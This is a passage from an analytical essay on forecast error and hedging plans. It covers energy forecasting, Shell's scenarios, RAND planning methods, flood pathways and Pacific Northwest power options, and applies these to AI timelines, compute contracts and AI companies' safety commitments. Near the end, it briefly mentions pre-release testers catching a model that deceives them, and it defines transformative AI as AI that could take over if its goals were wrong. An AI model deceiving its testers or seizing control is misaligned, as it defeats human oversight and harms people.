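A forecast can also change the outcome. In the 1970s France built nuclear plants to meet a rise in electricity demand projected by prominent scenarios, which wrongly assumed a link between economic growth and electricity use. According to *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen, 2021), the state-owned power company then promoted electric heating to create the demand, and the forecast came true.

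An audit would count the French forecast as a success, although its model was wrong. Self-fulfilling forecasts can therefore make the share of error from structural surprises look smaller than it is. The International Energy Agency's forecasts of new solar capacity, which were too low year after year, may have had a similar effect. Göke and colleagues suggest that higher forecasts could have encouraged more investment. If so, the low forecasts slowed the growth of solar power, which made them less wrong than they would otherwise have been.

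Other forecasts are self-defeating, as when a projection of runaway demand leads to efficiency standards. AI forecasts can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Companies that expect rapid progress buy more chips, which makes the progress more likely. A forecast of computing capacity can therefore come true even if customers never use the capacity. But alarming forecasts can lead governments and laboratories to slow down, as some company heads proposed in 2026.

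Self-defeating forecasts break the formula's assumption of independence, because the surprise is most likely when the forecast is too high. Suppose a forecast of AI progress is already 1.5 times too high, and the alarm it causes halves the outcome. The forecast is then three times too high, with a squared log error of 1.21. Squaring the two log errors separately and adding them gives only 0.64. The remaining 0.56 comes from the two errors combining and can't be assigned to either, so a share computed from the formula would mean little. How often this will happen is unknown, but the possibility is a reason to put more weight on the upper end of the ranges for computing, power and law.

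### When the model itself may be wrong

A modest share of the average error can still dominate the extreme cases. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this argument about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. When a report gives the probability of a disaster, it really gives the probability on condition that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

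Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster in that case, the total probability of disaster is just over one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

Such flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and retractions catch only the obvious errors. They distinguish failures of theory, model and calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test was a failure of the model. Its designers understood the physics but left out a reaction of lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

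A safety analysis for an American particle collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below one in 500 million a year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. Other researchers found a significant gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years.

The correction moves probabilities toward the middle, and it matters most for those near 0 or 100 percent. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters assigned a 2.3 percent chance to the Olympiad result that AI achieved in 2025. If they had assigned a 20 percent chance to their overall view of AI progress being wrong, and a 30 percent chance to the result in that case, their forecast would have been 7.8 percent.

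For moderate probabilities, the correction for a possibly flawed argument is usually small. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the chance of a flawed argument cannot be vastly larger than they are, as it can with a probability of one in a billion. Craig and colleagues raise the more practical objection that experts usually cannot judge the probability that a forecast rests on a flawed model. But leaving that probability out amounts to setting it at zero, which is almost certainly worse than a rough guess.

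Surprises also matter more for larger misses. In the example with a 10 percent chance of a surprise, surprises account for 23 percent of the squared error. If ordinary errors follow a bell curve, they alone would make a forecast wrong by more than a factor of 4 about once in 1,600 cases. With surprises included, this happens about once in 200 cases, and nearly nine in ten of those involve a surprise. Someone who worries only about very large misses should therefore worry mainly about surprises, even if surprises make up a small share of the average error.

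### Allowances in recent AI forecasts

Some AI forecasters now allow for flaws in their models. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project moved the median date for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He did this mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, which the model left out. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the model behind *AI 2027*, and thought the later date had held up better than the model's.

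Lifland's numbers can also be used to estimate the share. Measured in the logarithm of the years remaining, the distance from the median to the 90th percentile grew from about 2.0 to 2.2. The squared distances are about 4.0 and 4.9, so the allowance accounts for a little under a fifth of the squared spread on the late side. This calculation is crude, and the allowance covers a data problem that Lifland identified as well as unknown flaws, but the result is within the three-year range above.

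Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the mid-2026 update, thought the model too confident and cut its chance of an Automated Coder from 70 to 60 percent by January 2030 and from nearly 90 to 80 percent by January 2035. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, both cuts are consistent with a 25 percent chance that the model is flawed, if the chance of an Automated Coder given a flawed model is 30 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2035. Halstead did not publish such a calculation, and other combinations of numbers would also fit.

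By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in that update, because three methods, based on programmers' productivity, company revenue and METR's time horizons, gave similar dates. According to Ord and colleagues, a second argument reduces the chance of error only if it is independent of the first. The three methods come from one team and set a single quantity in the same model, so a flaw elsewhere in that model would affect all three dates.

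None of these allowances now covers political reaction, because AI Futures Project decided in mid-2026 to leave slowdowns out of its forecasts. In January, its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) still described the adjusted forecasts as predictions of what would happen in the world.

Ord's own forecast is much wider. The median is 2038 for transformative AI, by which Ord roughly means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of technological progress. Its 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. Ord bases this width mainly on the disagreement among well-informed experts and does not say how much of it allows for structural surprises.

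## How plans can hedge against structural surprises

A forecaster can allow for surprises by widening a range, but a planner still has to decide what to build. Craig and colleagues, who concluded that energy forecasters had underestimated the surprises their models left out, advise planners to use scenarios and to design for uncertainty. Some methods help planners think of surprises in advance, while others make a plan easier to change whatever the surprise is. Most accounts of these methods come from people who developed or used them, and nobody can observe how the same organization would have done without them.

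### Shell's scenarios

In 1965 Shell introduced a company-wide system that planned its finances six years ahead from a single forecast. A few years later Pierre Wack, a French planner at its London headquarters, began working on alternatives. His first scenarios, in 1971, mostly combined high and low values of familiar quantities such as economic growth. Managers already knew that the future was uncertain, and they learned little else from these scenarios.

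For the next set of scenarios, Wack's team separated what was bound to happen from what was still open. Wack compared the inevitable events to floods after monsoon rain on the upper Ganges: once the rain has fallen, floods downstream are certain, although nobody there has seen them yet. Ordinary oil forecasts started from demand and assumed that exporting countries would meet it. Wack's team asked whether each government would want to. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but few people to spend more money on. Iran could spend the money but lacked the reserves to keep raising output for long.

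Suppose a government needs $10 billion a year from oil. At $2 a barrel it must sell 5 billion barrels, but at $4 it needs to sell only half that. A higher price can therefore lead it to sell less oil, and a model in which supply follows demand cannot represent this.

The team concluded that oil prices would probably jump by the middle of the decade. To persuade managers, Wack also described the future most of them expected, with steady growth and stable prices, and showed that it required three miracles at once. Companies would have to find enormous new fields, exporters would have to deplete their oil for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, which had no spare capacity. Managers heard this in 1972 and early 1973. The embargo began in October 1973, and within three months oil prices had roughly quadrupled.

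In two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, Wack credited the scenarios with helping Shell adapt faster than its competitors, for example by investing less in refineries. But he admitted that before the embargo no more than a third of Shell's important decision centers had acted on them. Shell also owned less Middle Eastern oil than rivals such as Exxon and BP, so it had less to lose when governments took over the fields.

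The scenarios did not protect Shell from a related surprise. Around the time of the embargo, the company bought half of General Atomic, an American reactor builder, and it lost heavily when utilities canceled their orders. Shell's planners had foreseen expensive oil, but expensive energy also slowed the growth in electricity use that the reactor business depended on. The scenarios probably helped managers understand the embargo quickly once it came, but their effect on Shell's profits is unproven.

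### Searching for the ways a plan fails

Around 1990, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions in an existing plan, then pick out those that the plan cannot work without and that could plausibly fail during its lifetime. For each of these, they choose a signpost, an observable event that they agree in advance will lead them to change the plan. They then decide how to try to keep the assumption true and how to prepare in case it fails.

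In 2016, BART's planners might have chosen to monitor the assumption that office workers would keep commuting five days a week. As a signpost, they could have tracked the share of large employers that let staff regularly work from home. To prepare in case the assumption failed, BART could have looked for income other than fares, or ordered new cars under a contract that let it cancel some of them.

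The method works only if somebody writes down the assumption that later fails. The labor analysts of 1965 believed that paid work and raising children were incompatible, and they might never have listed this as an assumption because they considered it a fact.

Robust decision making, which RAND researchers also developed, uses a computer to help find the conditions in which a plan fails. Planners start with a plan, test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and amend it to address the failures. The method suits problems where experts cannot agree on probabilities, because planners do not have to predict the future before choosing a plan, as they usually do.

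Sundar, Lehner and colleagues, in *Identifying Robust Decarbonization Pathways for the Western U.S. Electric Power System*, applied this to a plan for cutting the western grid's carbon dioxide emissions by 60 percent between 2022 and 2040. They designed five low-cost versions of the grid with a planning model, each suited to a different possible climate. They then tested all five against 100 simulated climates for 2040, which changed electricity demand, river flows, wind, sunshine, and how well power plants ran. Every version ran short of power in some of those climates.

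Next they found the climate that caused the worst shortages in California, the region with the highest demand, and designed a sixth version for it. This version had more solar and gas plants and less wind power. It met demand in all 100 climates and cost roughly 5 percent more than the others.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Sundar and colleagues tested the new version on the same 100 climates they had picked the worst from. All 100 also came from one climate model and one path of global emissions. Because they differed only in climate, the test could show whether the grid was vulnerable to a dry, still winter but not to a surge in demand from data centers.

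Planners can also vary inputs other than the climate. In *Large Ensemble Exploration of Global Energy Transitions Under National Emissions Pledges*, Wessel, Iyer and colleagues varied 11 inputs, including population, technology costs and investment risk, and ran their model 5,760 times to cover every combination of settings. They then used scenario discovery, a statistical search for the few inputs that explain the outcomes of interest. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and 170 of those failures combine fast growth in demand with expensive gas. The planner then knows which combination to hedge against. But every run uses the same model, so a change that the model cannot represent will not appear in any of them.

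### Flood defenses and adaptive pathways

A plan made of adaptive pathways is a sequence of possible decisions with a signpost for each, so that planners do not have to choose everything at the start. Flood agencies use it because a sea wall lasts for decades and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. To find out how long they can wait, they work backward:

latest decision date = date when the present defense stops being enough − years needed to plan and build the next one

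Suppose an agency runs a flood barrier that can cope with another 60 centimeters of sea-level rise, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises 6 millimeters a year, the barrier lasts 100 years and the agency can wait 70 years to decide. At 12 millimeters a year, the barrier lasts 50 years and the agency can wait 20. The agency doesn't have to predict the rate today, but it must measure the rise and reserve the land that a replacement would need.

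Britain's Environment Agency adopted such a plan for the Thames Estuary in 2012. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and public attitudes to flooding. After a 2023 review, it brought forward the date for raising the defenses upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050. Monitoring therefore changed the plan, although it will take decades to learn whether the new date was right.

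The Netherlands combines pathways with measures that are easy to expand. Dutch engineers add about 12 million cubic meters of sand to the coast each year and can add more if the sea rises faster. Water boards also restrict building beside some dikes, which leaves room to widen them.

Sea level is an unusually good signpost because it changes slowly, everyone can measure it, and the plan does not affect it. Demand for a new service can change within a year or two. A signpost is useful only if it gives planners enough time to respond, so they have to respond faster when conditions change quickly.

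### The Northwest after 1980

Utilities in the Pacific Northwest took this approach after the WPPSS nuclear program failed. Kai Lee, a political scientist consulting for the region's new planning council, worked out the reasoning in *The Path Along the Ridge* (1983). The title comes from the council's chairman, Dan Evans, who compared the region to someone walking along a narrow ridge, unable to see as far as the next stride.

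In 1980 the region used about 16,600 average megawatts. If demand grows by 1.9 percent a year instead of the expected 1.6, it exceeds the forecast by about 270 average megawatts after five years and about 580 after ten, which is close to the output of a large reactor. A utility that can build a plant in five years instead of ten therefore makes less than half the error, even if its forecasters are no better.

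Large plants took ten years or more to plan and build, but much of that time was spent choosing a site, designing the plant and getting permits. Lee cites a study of 15 types of power resource in which the work before construction took between 36 and 77 percent of the total time. For every type except nuclear and geothermal plants, that work accounted for less than 15 percent of the cost. A utility could therefore do the slow, cheap work early and delay the expensive construction.

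The Northwest Power Planning Council's *1983 Northwest Conservation and Electric Power Plan* (1983) turned this into a procedure. The council estimated a range of demand growth, from 0.7 to 2.5 percent a year, instead of picking a most likely forecast. Over 20 years, the region would need between 250 and 10,700 megawatts beyond the plants already under construction. For comparison, Seattle used about 1,000 megawatts. For the high end, the council assumed that jobs in the region would grow more than twice as fast as in the rest of the country, which was faster than in the region's best five years.

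The council put conservation first, partly because the 1980 law required it and partly because saving a kilowatt-hour cost about 1.8 cents, compared with 4 cents to generate one in a new coal or nuclear plant. Conservation can also be added in small amounts, and each insulated house saves power immediately. The region had a power surplus in 1983, so Bonneville kept its insulation program small but ready to expand. But the council wanted new buildings to be efficient even during the surplus, because they last 30 years or more and some improvements are possible only during construction.

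The council proposed options for power plants. An option is a small payment now for the right, but not the obligation, to build or buy later. Bonneville would pay a developer to find a site, design a plant and get the permits, and the region would then decide when to start construction or whether to cancel. For a coal plant, this would cost as little as $48 per kilowatt and cut the remaining time from about ten years to just over five. That is only a few percent of the full cost, by Lee's figure of roughly $1 billion for a typical coal plant. Ordering the boiler as well would bring the total spent to $180 per kilowatt and the remaining time to four years. An option on the unfinished WPPSS Plant 4 was much less attractive because the plant would still have needed seven years.

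The council planned to revise its forecasts every two years and used a small dam to illustrate how a revision could change a project's schedule. Under the high forecast of 1983, the region would start licensing the dam in 1984 and build it as soon as the permits were ready. If a lower forecast in 1985 showed that nobody would need the dam before 1990, the region could finish the licensing in 1986, hold the permits for two years, and decide in 1988 whether to build.

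For its 1986 plan, what is now the Northwest Power and Conservation Council simulated the power system over many possible paths of demand. It chose a rule of buying enough options to cover 90 percent of those paths but starting construction only for the middle one. Always building for the highest path would have cost nearly $1.7 billion more on average, compared with an expected total system cost of about $30 billion. Average costs were about the same if the region built for anything between the 30th and 60th percentile of demand. These savings come from a simulation in which the council chose the range of demand, so they do not prove that the rule worked in practice.

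In 1968 the Bonneville Power Administration and its customers planned 22 nuclear and coal plants. In 1990 Bonneville began to buy options, and its *Payment of Preconstruction and Investigation Expenses to Sponsors* (1992) explains why it paid developers' early costs. In September 1993 it signed agreements for three gas-fired plants in Washington and Oregon, according to its *Resource Contingency Program*. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the head of Bonneville did not expect to see another nuclear or coal plant in the region in his lifetime.

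Lee and the utilities had foreseen several difficulties. Regulators usually approved a large plant only if the developer could show that customers needed it, but the point of an option is to get approval before anyone knows whether they will need it. A developer could also lose skilled staff while a project waited. If a project was on hold for about five years, shifts in regulation and financing would almost certainly require changes to its design.

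Holding a plant in reserve is cheap only if planners stop before the expensive part of construction, and the region already had an example of stopping too late. Bonneville suspended construction of WPPSS Plants 1 and 3 when they were 65 and 76 percent complete, and paid to preserve them until WPPSS gave them up in 1994, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's history. The 1986 plan had listed the risks of waiting, including stricter earthquake rules, expired permits and claims from the bondholders of Plants 4 and 5.

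The council estimates that conservation has saved the region more than 7,000 average megawatts since around 1980, several times what Plants 4 and 5 would have produced. The estimate depends on how much electricity people would have used otherwise, and it includes savings from federal efficiency standards. The new approach did not prevent shortages. In 2000 and 2001, during a drought and the California power crisis, Bonneville paid aluminum smelters to stop using electricity.

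Bonneville still plans for a range of demand growth. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Council briefings* (2025) put the cost of the resources Bonneville would need by 2045 at $800 million in the base case and $35 billion if demand grows quickly. Because that range is so wide, postponing the choice of resources is quite valuable.

### What an option is worth

Suppose a plant costs 100 to build now. Alternatively, the utility can pay 10 for an option and wait. If it turns out to need the plant, it pays another 110, because building later costs more. If p is the chance that it will need the plant,

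average cost of the option = 10 + 110 × p

The option's average cost is less than 100 as long as p, the chance of need, is below 90 ÷ 110, or about 82 percent. At a 50 percent chance, the average cost is 65.

The calculation leaves out the cost of delay. A utility that waits may have to buy expensive power, or cut off customers, until the plant is ready. If this costs D,

average cost of the option = 10 + (110 + D) × p

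If D is 40, the option is cheaper only when the chance of need is below 60 percent. At a 70 percent chance, the option costs 87 without the delay and 115 with it, so the delay changes it from the cheaper choice to the more expensive one.

The utility can also do nothing and start from scratch if it needs the plant. This saves the 10 but makes the delay longer. In the next table, the delay costs 20 with an option and 60 without one.

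| Chance of need | Build now | Buy the option | Do nothing yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 36 | 34 |
| 50% | 100 | 75 | 85 |
| 80% | 100 | 114 | 136 |

With these numbers, the option is the best choice when the chance of need is between 25 and 69 percent. This helps a planner who distrusts the forecast, because the decision is the same anywhere in that range. The option also works whether demand falls short because of a recession, a new law or a change in habits, so the planner does not have to think of the cause, as a scenario writer does. But a planner who is confident of an 80 percent chance will build now, and will be exposed if a structural surprise has made that figure wrong. Ranges based on past forecast errors help here because they usually lower such confident estimates.

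### Computing contracts

AI companies face the same choice when they reserve computing capacity. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. That comparison ignores growth, and revenue had been $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. But the plan depends on growth continuing, and the total does not separate out spending that Anthropic could cancel or postpone.

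Suppose a company is sure it will need 100 units of capacity and thinks there is a 50 percent chance it will need 100 more. A fixed contract for all 200 costs 200. Under a staged contract, it buys the first 100, pays 10 to reserve the rest, and pays 110 later if it needs them, for an average cost of 165. The staged contract stays cheaper unless running short would cost the company more than 70. In a race for customers, a shortage might well cost more than that, because a company without enough chips has to turn customers away or train a weaker model.

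Flexibility also costs money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter and blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Sellers charge more for these contracts because they bear the risk that the buyer will leave.

That risk is hard to insure. Lee argued that regional options would let many utilities share the cost of a project nobody turned out to need. This works best when the buyers' needs differ. If a new law, a fall in share prices or local opposition slowed the whole AI industry, most buyers would cancel at once, leaving whoever sold them the options with the idle capacity. Long fixed contracts do not remove the loss, because if the buyer cannot pay, its lenders and suppliers bear it, as bondholders did with WPPSS.

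A developer can build a data center in stages, much like a power plant. Permits and a grid connection can take years but cost little compared with the chips, which become outdated within a few years. The developer can therefore secure the site early and order the chips late. After the votes of November 2026, a sensible developer would also secure more sites than it needs.

But one company's hedge can make another's forecast wrong, since utilities may count each of those applications as future demand. In Ohio, reserving power had cost data centers almost nothing. In 2025, the state's regulators let the utility AEP Ohio charge new data centers for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

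### Safety commitments triggered by tests

Several AI companies have adopted safety policies that resemble adaptive pathways. Each company defines a dangerous capability, such as helping people without expert training make biological weapons, and tests each new model for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards before going further. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set such thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

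The policies have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and misuse, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

These cases also show how vague the triggers are. A gauge can measure sea level, but a company has to judge from several imperfect tests whether a model would really help someone make a weapon. Anthropic acted without a clear answer, which was the cautious choice. A company under more pressure could use the same uncertainty as a reason to wait for better evidence.

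Companies can also rewrite the policy. Days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model from sophisticated insiders. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, a decision that critics cited in a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety that November.

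So far, companies have mostly kept the commitments that added safeguards to a product they could still sell, and weakened the ones that might have required them to pause. This is partly because an AI company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to companies that do not, whereas London loses nothing to a competitor when it raises its flood walls. A company has the most to lose by keeping its promise when the trigger is reached. Companies argue, with some justification, that a pause by one of them would do little for safety if the others carried on.

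Laws can make such promises firmer. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That fine is small for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. Developers may also change the framework if they publish their reasons, so the law holds them only to their current promises.

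### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would give outside testers time to examine a much stronger model before its work becomes part of its successor. It would be a legal requirement for all frontier companies, so obeying it would not put any company behind rivals under the same law.

How much a check delays development depends on how much work can continue during the wait. If a company produces a new generation every six months and can do nothing on the next until the wait is over, a two-month wait makes the cycle a third longer, and a three-month wait makes it half longer. In practice, engineers would keep working with the older model, so the delay would be shorter. The delay would take up a larger share of the cycle if AI research sped up, which is when a check would matter most.

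A fixed wait needs less forecasting than the other hedges, because nobody has to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive or name it in advance. But regulators would still have to define "much stronger", and a company could avoid the rule by releasing several models that are each only slightly stronger than the last. The wait is also useful only if somebody can act on what the testers find. Amodei's plan would let the government block risky training, which could meet this need.

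The wait also covers only problems that appear within 90 days of testing. In that time, testers might catch a model that deceives them or writes insecure code. But most of the structural surprises in energy, transport and employment took years to develop, as people changed their habits and governments changed the rules. To hedge against such changes, companies and governments would need to keep watching signposts after the model is in use, such as local votes on data centers or changes in how employers hire.
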